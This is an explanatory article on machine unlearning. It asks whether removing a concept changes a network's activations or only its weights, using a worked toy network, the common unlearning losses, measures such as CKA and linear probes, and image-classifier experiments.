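# Does unlearning a concept change a neural network's activations or only its weights?

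## What does it mean to unlearn a concept in the weights or in the activations?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained model has learned, such as the influence of certain training examples, a category of images, or a body of facts. The term covers quite different techniques, and researchers disagree about what these techniques do inside the model. After unlearning, a network may stop naming a thing but still compute everything needed to name it.

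A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. The weights are numbers set during training. They determine what the network computes on any input and stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers each layer computes, and the network recomputes them for every input. In a simple layer, each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

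The last layer is the head. In an image classifier, it turns the final activations into one score per class. In a language model, it turns them into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes how a language model condenses all the preceding text at each position into one list of numbers, from which the head predicts the next token. Much of the research on unlearning concerns activation structure, meaning how the activations of many inputs lie relative to one another: which inputs cluster, how far apart the clusters are, and along which directions they differ.

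People want unlearning for several reasons. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover models trained on the data, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still disputed. Copyright holders have a similar interest. Developers may want to remove hazardous knowledge, which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) roughly measures with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Training data can also turn out to be faulty or poisoned by an attacker. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data is the obvious remedy, but it takes about as much computation as the original training, so most methods edit the existing network.

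### How a change in the weights reaches the activations

With the same weights and the same input, a network computes the same activations, apart from rounding. So if the activations on a fixed input change by more than rounding error, the weights must have changed. But a change in the weights doesn't always change the activations on that input.

Computation runs from the input to the output head, so an edit to a layer can change only that layer and the ones after it. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, uses this fact to build test cases by making a language model unlearn invented facts while freezing every layer below a chosen depth. The activations below that depth are bit-for-bit identical to those of the model before unlearning, so those layers still encode whatever they did before, however thoroughly the facts disappear from the model's outputs.

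An edit to the weights can also leave the activations for some inputs unchanged. Each weight multiplies an incoming activation, so changing the weight has no effect when that activation is zero. When a language model generates text, each word it produces becomes part of its input. The original and edited models therefore have different inputs after the first word that differs, so a fair comparison of their activations has to give both the same text.

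Weights can even change without any effect on what the network computes. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives a short proof for a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU that acts on each unit separately. Let $P$ be a permutation, a table that only reorders the hidden units. Replace $W_1$ by $PW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2P^\top$. Then

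$$W_2P^\top\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

The first step works because reordering the units before or after $\sigma$ gives the same result, and the second because $P^\top$ undoes $P$. Nearly every entry in the two tables may now be different, but the network gives the same output on every input. Its activation structure is also the same, since the hidden layer contains the same numbers in another order.

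Scaling a network's weights can change its activations without changing its output. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the output the same, but it reduces the unit's activation to a hundredth and changes the distances between inputs in that layer. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists scaling among the weight changes that preserve a network's function, and shows that the effect on activation structure can be drastic in networks with more units than they need.

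The claim that unlearning changed "only the weights" is therefore unclear unless we specify a layer and a set of inputs. For example, an edit confined to the head leaves the activations in every earlier layer unchanged but changes the class scores, which are activations too.

### Three edits to a small network

A network small enough to work out by hand illustrates the differences. It sorts inputs into three classes, A, B and C. An A input is (1, 0, 0), a B input is (0, 1, 0), a C input is (0, 0, 1), and a blank input is (0, 0, 0). The first layer has three ReLU units, each of which detects one class. The A detector has incoming weights (1, 0, 0), so it outputs 1 on an A input and 0 on the rest. The other two detectors work the same way.

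The next layer combines the detectors into two features. The first is twice the B detector minus twice the C detector, and the second is twice the A detector. Class A has the features (0, 2), class B has (2, 0), class C has (−2, 0), and a blank input has (0, 0). The head has one row of weights per class, equal to that class's features. It scores a class by multiplying that class's row by the input's features entry by entry and adding the results. An A input scores 4 for A and 0 for B and C. Softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, then gives A a probability of 96 per cent.

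Each of the edits below starts afresh from this network. The table gives the numbers on an A input.

| Network | A detector | Features | Scores for A, B, C | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | (0, 2) | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 |
| Edit 1: reverse A's head row | 1 | (0, 2) | −4, 0, 0 | 0.01 |
| Edit 2: cut the link to the second feature | 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| Edit 3: shrink the detector's weights | 0.01 | (0, 0.02) | 0.04, 0, 0 | 0.34 |

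Edit 1 sets A's row in the head to (0, −2). A's score is now minus twice the second feature, which is never negative, so the score is never above zero. The higher of B's and C's scores is never below zero. A therefore never has the highest score on its own, though it still ties with B and C on a blank input, as it did before. The network still classifies B and C inputs correctly. The edit doesn't change any feature on any input, and flipping the sign of the −2 restores the original network.

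Edit 2 sets to zero the weight that carries the A detector's output to the second feature. An A input now has the features (0, 0), the same as a blank input, so no head that reads only the features can tell the two apart. Whether A has disappeared from the features depends on what it is compared with, though. A still lies halfway between B at (2, 0) and C at (−2, 0). A simple classifier that scores B as twice the first feature, C as minus twice the first feature and A as a constant 1 classifies all three correctly. A single straight line cannot separate A from B and C, however, because A lies between them. A can still be detected one layer earlier, where the A detector outputs 1 on every A input. On B and C inputs, the edit changes no activations, because the removed connection carried a zero.

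Edit 3 leaves the connections in place and divides the A detector's incoming weights by 100, from (1, 0, 0) to (0.01, 0, 0). With exact arithmetic, the network would still choose A, by 0.04 to 0. But if every unit's output carries a random error of about 0.1, an activation of 0.01 is far below the noise, and neither the head nor an outside observer can detect it from any single input. (Noise in the input itself would shrink along with the signal, so the signal would stay readable.) The weights still point in the same direction, so someone who inspects them can read off what an A looks like, and multiplying them by 100 restores the detector.

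### What the losses of the main methods act on

Practical methods find such edits by training instead of choosing them by hand. They define a number called a loss, and gradient descent changes the weights step by step to lower it. The most widely used losses for language models can be written with a few symbols. Let θ be the weights, $x$ a prompt, $y$ the answer to that prompt in the training data, and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the probability the network assigns to that answer. $F$ is the forget set, the data whose influence training should remove, and $R$ is the retain set, the data whose influence it should preserve. $\mathbb{E}_F$ and $\mathbb{E}_R$ are averages over the two sets.

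Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_\theta(y|x)$, which is small when the network finds the right answer likely. Gradient ascent reverses the sign on the forget set:

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log p_\theta(y|x)].$$

Raising the training loss on the forget set is meant to roughly undo the steps that once lowered it. But because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, $L_{\mathrm{GA}}$ goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) notes that this makes it hard for the procedure to converge. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, for a linear classifier, the gradient from an example stays roughly constant in size even after the classifier has stopped predicting it, so the weights keep moving away from their starting values.

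Gradient difference adds a counterweight. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which a model has to forget some of 200 fictitious authors, gives it as the training loss on the retain set minus the training loss on the forget set. In the same symbols:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_F[\log p_\theta(y|x)] - \mathbb{E}_R[\log p_\theta(y|x)].$$

The second term keeps the retained answers likely. It does nothing to bound the first.

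Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, does put a floor under the forgetting term. It compares the edited network with a frozen copy of the original, whose probabilities are $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\!\left[\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The ratio inside the brackets, $r$, starts at 1. As the answer becomes less likely, $r$ falls towards 0, and the loss also falls towards 0 but never below it. Differentiating the formula shows that NPO pushes on each example in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with the strength multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1, and the positive number β sets how quickly it falls as the answer becomes less likely. Once an answer is a thousand times less likely, the factor is about 0.002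 if β is 1, but still about two thirds if β is 0.1, the value in Kaleem's experiments. As β approaches 0, NPO turns into gradient ascent. Researchers often add a retain term to NPO as well.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on another quantity. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

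$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_F\,\lVert h_\theta^{(l)}(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\lVert h_\theta^{(l)}(x) - h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(l)}(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $x$ is a whole text and $h_\theta^{(l)}(x)$ is the activations at layer $l$, averaged over its tokens. The vector $u$ is a fixed unit vector in a random direction, and the number $c$ sets how far along that direction the target lies. The first term pulls the activations of all forget texts towards the single point $cu$. The second term keeps the activations of retain texts near those of the frozen original model, $h_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(l)}(x)$, and $\alpha$ weights this term. An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced RMU, used a less arbitrary target. It subtracted the activations on the prompt "You are an expert at" some hazardous subject from those on "You are a novice at" the same subject, and pushed activations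 along the difference.

Where a method measures its loss is a separate question from which weights it can change. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO all measure loss at the output. Every weight that feeds into the output can move unless the developer freezes it, but these losses don't require the activations of a middle layer to change. In the small network, with A inputs as the forget set, $L_{\mathrm{GA}}$ is about −4.7 after Edit 1 and about −1.1 after Edit 2. Lower is better on this measure, so Edit 1 scores much better even though it leaves every feature in place. NPO ranks the two edits in the same order. Gradient descent would move the earlier weights as well as the head, since the output depends on both, but how far the earlier weights move in a real network has to be measured.

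The RMU loss does not include the head, so if RMU were applied at the feature layer, Edit 1 would not reduce the loss. RMU can succeed only if the activations of forget data at layer $l$ change, and only the weights of layer $l$ and the layers before it can change them. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that updating layer $l$ and the two before it is enough in practice. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer and the trainable layers as separate settings, so few or many layers can be trained for the same target layer.

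After such an edit, the later layers keep their old weights but receive unfamiliar activations. Dang and colleagues argue that this lowers the model's confidence in each token and leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that should forget that a character's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. If RMU moves the activations for both facts to the same point, the later layers cannot distinguish the parents, and the model has to give the same answer for both. RMU therefore changes activations by design. However, its loss does not constrain the layers well below $l$, and it has no term for the information that remains in the weights.

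### Suppression, and three standards of removal

A concept is suppressed when the network still encodes it but it no longer shows in the outputs. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to image classifiers, meaning that a class's representations remain in the intermediate layers but are masked at the output. Bogen and colleagues use the word more loosely, for anything that keeps content out of a model's outputs, including filters outside the model. Edit 1 is suppression in both senses. It is harder to say what would count as more than suppression, because the literature contains at least three conflicting standards of removal.

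The most strictly worded definition of unlearning in the activations is that nobody can read the concept from any layer. This is close to what Jang and colleagues call deletion, the complete removal of class-specific representations from all layers, although they test for it by putting features back and checking whether the class returns. The more common test is a linear probe. A researcher runs many inputs with known labels through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of those activations. The researcher then tests the classifier on inputs that weren't used to fit it. Kaleem, for example, uses the birth cities of invented people as the facts, and scores each probe only on people whose prompts weren't used to fit it. The probe can succeed only if people with the same city share some direction in the activations.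 There are twelve possible cities, so guessing would be right about 8 per cent of the time.

Edit 1 fails this standard at every layer, and Edit 2 fails it at the detectors. Edit 3 may pass, depending on the noise. Taken literally, the standard is too strict when the concept is a class of images, because a good enough classifier could identify the class from the raw input alone. The standard is more reasonable for facts. An invented name does not contain a birth city, so if a probe finds the city in the activations, it must have come from the weights. A failed probe is weaker evidence, since the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can detect.

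Another standard compares the edited model with a retrained one, which is trained in the same way but without the forget set. Unlearning has succeeded if nobody can distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues describe the goal this way, and so does *TOFU*, which statistically compares the probability each model assigns to correct answers relative to false ones. The comparison has to be statistical because retrained models also differ from each other when they have different random starting points.

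Several early definitions made the comparison on the weights themselves. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, object that different data can produce the same weights. Training moves the weights by the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and a different batch can give practically the same average. A model's owner could therefore replace every batch that contained the unwanted example, arrive at the same weights, and declare the example unlearned without having changed the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure and cannot be determined from the finished weights.

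*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) compares models by their outputs instead of their weights. It adds that definitions tied to a retrained model are generally hard to audit, because unlearning is meant to avoid the computation that retraining requires. Bogen and colleagues raise a different doubt about retraining without the unwanted data, which many papers call the "gold standard": somebody has to decide which data to leave out. A model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman meets this standard perfectly, but it may still have the concept and produce something very like him, having learned from photographs of people in costume.

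Under the last of the three, a concept has been removed if the edited model relearns it no faster than a model could learn it for the first time. In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune the edited model and measure how quickly the concept returns. Fine-tuning on a fact teaches that fact to any model, so Kaleem fine-tunes on half of the forgotten people and measures the gain on the other half, whose cities are not in the fine-tuning data. He repeats the procedure with people the model had never learned about, to see how much improvement comes from practice with the format alone.

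This standard can detect traces that a probe misses, because further training starts from the weights. After Edit 3, a probe at the detector layer may find only noise. But retraining would only have to enlarge one set of weights, whereas a network that had never been trained on an A would have to find the right direction and then connect it to the head. Something similar seems to happen in Kaleem's small language models. After either NPO or RMU, probes did about as badly as on a model that had never learned the facts, but the unlearned models relearned the facts faster than that model learned them.

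## How is a change in activation structure measured?

Researchers usually run the same $n$ inputs through the original network and the edited one and record the activations at one layer. They write the activations as two tables, $X$ for the original network and $Y$ for the edited one, each with one row per input and one column per unit. The measures differ in what they compute from $X$ and $Y$, and each can miss changes that another detects.

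This is easy to check by hand in the small three-class network, especially with a fourth edit that causes no forgetting. Edit 4 multiplies the weight from the A detector to the second feature by 100, so an A input has the features (0, 200) instead of (0, 2). The network still classifies all three classes correctly and gives A a higher probability than before.

### Distance and direction

Displacement is the straight-line distance between an input's old and new activations, $\lVert h_{\mathrm{new}}(x)-h_{\mathrm{old}}(x)\rVert$. Under Edit 2, which cuts the link to the second feature, an A input moves by 2, while B and C inputs don't move. Displacement means little unless it is compared with the length of the layer's activations, because a displacement of 2 is large if they are about 2 long and negligible if they are about 200 long.

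Cosine similarity compares directions instead:

$$\cos(x)=\frac{h_{\mathrm{old}}(x)\cdot h_{\mathrm{new}}(x)}{\lVert h_{\mathrm{old}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_{\mathrm{new}}(x)\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because it ignores length, it is 1 for Edit 3, which shrinks A's features from (0, 2) to (0, 0.02). It can also hide a deletion when all activations share a large component. If every input had a third feature with the value 100, deleting A's second feature would lower the cosine similarity only to 0.9998. Subtracting the average activation first avoids this problem.

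Both measures compare the networks unit by unit. This is reasonable for an edited copy, whose units stay in the same positions, but not for a retrained reference, which may have learned the same features in different units.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary second most, and so on. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, use it for three measures of change in language models. PCA similarity is the cosine between the first principal component before and after unlearning. PCA shift is the movement of the average activation along the original network's first two components. Mean PCA distance is the length of that movement averaged over all $L$ layers:

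$$D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\Delta_{i,1}^2+\Delta_{i,2}^2},$$

where $\Delta_{i,k}$ is the change in layer $i$'s average activation along the original's $k$-th component.

These measures use at most two directions out of the thousands in a large model, so a concept encoded along any other direction can vanish without affecting them. Averaging over inputs also lets opposite movements cancel out. For PCA similarity, the error bound given by Xu and colleagues grows with the size of the change divided by the gap between the two largest variances, so when the gap is small, a slight edit can rotate the first component by a large angle. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so a similarity of −1 may be only an artifact of the fitting procedure.

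Mean PCA distance also has no common scale across models. Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent with the same learning rate to two models. Qwen3-14B had a distance of 25.88 but still scored 75.2 per cent on the forget set, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a distance of only 1.79 and scored 0.1 per cent. The distance was more useful within a single model and a fixed relearning procedure, where larger values before relearning went with poorer recovery.

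### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks, looks at how the inputs lie relative to one another. The researcher first subtracts each column's average from that column, so that the activations are centred on zero. Multiplying the table by its own transpose then gives a Gram matrix, $K=XX^\top$, with one entry for every pair of inputs. An entry is positive if the two inputs lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides. The edited network has its own Gram matrix, $L=YY^\top$. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers:

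$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(L^2)}}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

In the small network, the features of A, B and C are (0, 2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and their average is (0, 2/3). After centring they are (0, 4/3), (2, −2/3) and (−2, −2/3), so $X^\top X$ has 8 and 8/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Edit 2 deletes A's feature direction and moves A to (0, 0). The three points now average to zero, and both $Y^\top Y$ and $X^\top Y$ have 8 and 0 on the diagonal. Therefore

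$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{8^2}{\sqrt{8^2+(8/3)^2}\times 8}=\sqrt{0.9}\approx 0.95.$$

Edit 1 only reverses A's row in the head, so the features don't change and the CKA is exactly 1. Edit 2 deletes A's feature, but its CKA is still close to 1. A high CKA therefore does not show that a concept survived.

The reason is that CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, deleting component $u$ gives

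$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_u^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}.$$

If activations vary equally along a hundred directions, deleting one direction still leaves a CKA of 0.995 with the original activations. A concept that occupies one direction among thousands could therefore disappear completely without noticeably lowering the score.

A low CKA is no better as evidence that a concept has gone. Edit 4 makes A's feature a hundred times stronger, and CKA falls to 0.32. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a more extreme case. Researchers took two identical sets of activations and moved a single input in one of them. CKA dropped almost to zero, but the classes remained just as easy to separate. The researchers could also adjust several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's behaviour. A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret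 on its own, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes the same criticism of CKA values in general.

CKA doesn't change when the units are reordered, the activations are rotated or all of them are multiplied by the same number, so it can compare an edited network with a retrained one. It does change under other invertible linear transformations, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes, even though a linear head could undo them. For example, dividing the A detector's incoming weights by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's outputs the same on every input but lowers CKA at the detector layer to 0.89.

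Scaling all the features can also matter, even though it leaves CKA at 1. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) consider two networks that give the same outputs on a set of inputs. They train only the head of each network, for one step on one example, and measure how much the predictions then disagree. They prove that the squared disagreement, divided by the squared sizes of the step and the gradient and summed over the examples, equals the squared difference between the two uncentred Gram matrices. For example, if the first network's features are twice as large as the second's and its head weights are half as large, the outputs agree and CKA is 1, but a single step on the head changes the first network's predictions four times as much as the second's.

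The choice of inputs can also cause CKA to miss a change. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on unlearning image classes, combines two CKA scores into one. The first is CKA with the original network on the retain set, which should stay high. The second is one minus CKA with the original on the forget set, so it counts any rearrangement of the forget inputs as forgetting. When the forget set is a single class, centring removes that class's average position, so the whole class could move as a block and its CKA would still be 1. Where a retrained reference is available, *POUR* uses CKA with that network on the forget set instead.

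Finally, CKA is symmetric, so swapping $X$ and $Y$ gives the same number. Reversing Edit 2, so that the network gains A's feature, also gives 0.95. This matters most when comparing an edited network with a retrained reference, because the same score could mean either that the edited network lacks a feature the retrained one has, or that it failed to forget a feature the retrained one never learned.

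Dolgova and colleagues therefore measure the two differences separately. They train several networks from different random starts, split each network's centred activations into principal components, and record how strongly the network responds to each input along each component. They group similar response patterns across the networks and treat each group as one feature, with an average strength. They can then look for features that appear only in the retrained networks or only in the unlearned ones.

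### Reading the concept from the activations

Displacement, PCA and CKA can all be computed without class labels, but testing for a particular concept requires them. The simplest test is nearest-class-centre accuracy. The researcher averages the activations of each class to find its centre, then assigns every new input to the class with the nearest centre. This suits image classifiers because long training tends to gather each class's activations tightly around their centre and space the centres evenly. Le and colleagues build on this pattern, which is called neural collapse.

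After Edit 2, A's centre is (0, 0), at a distance of 2 from the centres of B and C, so the test still identifies every A input. If blank inputs formed a fourth class, the test could not separate them from A inputs, since their features are also (0, 0). The test also gives every direction equal weight, so large variation unrelated to the classes can hide a small difference between their centres.

The table gives the results for the feature layer, without noise, using one input from each class.

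| Measure | Edit 1: reverse A's head row | Edit 2: cut the link | Edit 3: shrink the detector | Edit 4: strengthen the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of A | 0 | 2 | 1.98 | 198 |
| Cosine similarity for A | 1 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| PCA similarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PCA distance | 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 66 |
| CKA | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Nearest centre identifies A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
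| Network's answer on an A input | B or C | three-way tie | A, narrowly | A |

Of the measures that change under any of the edits, all except cosine similarity change most under Edit 4, even though the network forgets nothing. Edit 1 stops the network from recognising A but changes none of the measures.

A linear probe is more flexible than the nearest-centre test because it learns how much weight to give each unit, but this also means it can overfit. When a layer has more units than there are training examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones. If the same person appears in both the training and the test prompts, the probe may have memorised which city goes with which name, so Kaleem tests his probes only on people who don't appear in the training prompts.

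When the same entities have to appear in both sets, researchers can use a control task. They give each entity a random label, keep that label across all its prompts, and train a second probe of the same kind to predict it. Only the amount by which the first probe's accuracy exceeds the second's is evidence that the activations encode the concept. Both controls guard against false positives, but neither helps when a probe misses information that the activations contain.

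Probes can also be used to check the other measures. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tests whether similarity scores track differences in probing accuracy in the language model BERT. Probing accuracy depends strongly on the layer and only weakly on the random starting point, so a good measure should respond more to the layer. On two language tasks, CKA tracked probing accuracy better than a measure based on canonical correlations, as did Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. CKA can therefore detect broad differences between layers, but one concept may be too small a part of a layer to affect it.

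The logit lens needs no training. In a language model, the researcher takes the activations at a middle layer and applies the final normalisation and the head to them, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

$$p^{(l)}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_{\mathrm{head}}\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\right).$$

If the forgotten answer is likely at layer 20 but not at the output, the later layers have suppressed it. A low probability at layer 20 is only weak evidence that the answer is absent there, because the layer may encode it along directions that the head doesn't use. The result also depends on which head is applied. On the features after Edit 1, the edited head gives A a score of −4 and the original head gives it 4.

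Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without being told which ones. The common TopK version, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) sets out, turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds the activation from it:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. To study unlearning, a researcher can train the autoencoder on the original model, find the features that respond to the forget set, and check whether they still respond to the edited model's activations. But the autoencoder has only learned to reconstruct activations like the original model's. If the reconstruction error rises after the edit, a feature that stops responding may mean that the concept is gone, or that the edited model represents it in a way the autoencoder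 doesn't capture. Training a new autoencoder on the edited model avoids this problem, but the researcher then has to match two different lists of features.

### Moved, unreadable or unused

Three claims about unlearning are distinct, though papers often treat them as one: that the activations moved, that the concept can no longer be read from them, and that the network no longer uses it. Edit 4 moves the activations a long way, but A can still be read from them and the network still uses it. After Edit 2, the A detector's output is unchanged and a probe can read A from it perfectly, but nothing later in the network depends on that output. Displacement, PCA and CKA provide evidence on the first claim, and probes and the other reading tests provide evidence on the second.

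Testing whether a network uses a concept requires an intervention. In an ablation, the researcher deletes part of the activations while the network runs and checks whether the output changes. After Edit 2, setting the A detector to zero has no effect. After Edit 1, setting the second feature to zero on an A input raises A's probability from 0.01 to 0.33, so the network still uses the feature, but now to rule A out.

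Researchers can also use activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. When the original head receives features from the network with Edit 1, it gives A a probability of 0.96, so those features still contain everything the head needs. With features from the network with Edit 2, the probability is 0.33. Jang and colleagues use a related test, putting class features back to see whether the class returns.

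Interventions can also mislead. An ablation may have no effect because the network stores a second copy of the information elsewhere. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that patching along a chosen direction can change the output as intended and still misrepresent how the network works.

A layer with two units is enough to produce such an illusion. The first unit is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. The second unit affects the output but is 0 on every input tested. Suppose we patch only the diagonal direction, (1, 1), from an input with the concept, whose activations are (1, 0), into one without it, whose activations are (0, 0). The diagonal component of (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), so the patched activations become (0.5, 0.5). The second unit is now active and the output changes, although the network never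 used the concept. We can detect the illusion by copying the whole layer instead, which gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the output.

### Structure that comes from the inputs

A more general objection to drawing conclusions from activations is that a layer's activations are a transformation of its inputs, so they carry over patterns in the inputs whether or not the network uses them. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model.

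One of its examples is a network that takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated. If all the data happen to lie on a complicated curve, that curve will appear in the activations, and a researcher may mistake it for something the network has learned. In another example, a model represents colour and shape separately, and later layers use each on its own. A sparse autoencoder given red and blue squares and circles will tend to learn four features, one per combination, because then only one has to be active at a time. These features make sense to a person but don't match the ones the model uses. A commenter suggested that none of this was a knockdown argument. The reply was that this was correct, and that the title includes only the words "may be".

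In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. For 100 features per autoencoder, another language model explained what each feature responds to, then used the explanation to judge which marked words in a text activated the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the explanations worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

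Heap and colleagues also fed the trained models fresh random numbers in place of each word's usual input, and scores fell to about chance. The scores therefore seem to depend heavily on regularities in the text. Training still had an effect that the scores did not capture. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while most of those in random networks still responded to only one word or a few.

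A cluster of forget-set images in an edited network is weak evidence that the network kept the class, because pictures of cats resemble each other and even a network never trained on cats may group them together. The remedy is to apply the same measure to a control model. A network with random weights shows how much of the structure comes from the inputs and the architecture alone. A network retrained without the forget set is a stricter control, because it also includes whatever the network learns about cats from pictures of other animals. If a probe identifies cats with 90 per cent accuracy in both the edited network and the retrained one, that accuracy is no evidence that the edited network retained anything from the forget set.

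The problem is smaller for invented facts, because a model that has never learned them should score at chance. Kaleem uses such models as controls to calibrate his tests. If the edited network scores higher than the control, the extra information must come from its training, but finding out whether the network uses that information still requires an intervention.

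## What happens inside image models when a class or concept is unlearned?

Image classifiers are convenient for testing whether an unlearned concept remains in a network, because every image has a label and it is practical to retrain the network without a class for comparison. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) removed whole classes from the outputs of such networks and then tried to read those classes from the activations.

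The experiments used three collections of small photographs: CIFAR-10 with ten classes, CIFAR-100 with a hundred and Tiny-ImageNet with two hundred. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, was trained on the CIFAR sets, and the larger ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. Each experiment unlearned either a single class or several at once (three in CIFAR-10, ten in CIFAR-100 and twenty in Tiny-ImageNet), and was repeated with five to ten choices of class. The reference was a network trained from scratch on the retain set.

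They tested seven unlearning methods. The simplest continues training on the retain set alone. NegGrad+ is gradient difference applied to images. Random-label training trains the network on forget images with randomly chosen wrong labels. SalUn does the same but updates only the half of the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. UNSIR damages the network with noise designed to raise the loss on the forget class, then repairs it with retain data. The SVD method finds the directions in the activations that distinguish the forget class and suppresses them in the weights, without any training.

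After each edit, Gao and colleagues replaced the head with a linear probe, froze the layers below it, and trained the probe on labelled images of all classes, including the forgotten ones. They also measured nearest-class-centre accuracy. The table gives percentage accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class: output | CIFAR-10, 1 class: probe | CIFAR-10, 1 class: nearest centre | CIFAR-100, 1 class: probe | CIFAR-100, 10 classes: probe |
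|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 | 75.00 | 75.90 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.00 | 77.35 | 47.06 | 85.20 | 60.94 |
| Training on retain set only | 47.67 | 89.71 | 89.63 | 73.80 | 74.50 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 | 67.20 | 62.32 |
| SVD | 0.00 | 61.80 | 34.54 | 67.00 | 74.08 |
| Random-label | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 | 79.00 | 72.08 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 | 77.80 | 72.66 |
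| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 | 72.40 | 66.92 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 62.72 | 73.60 | 67.64 |

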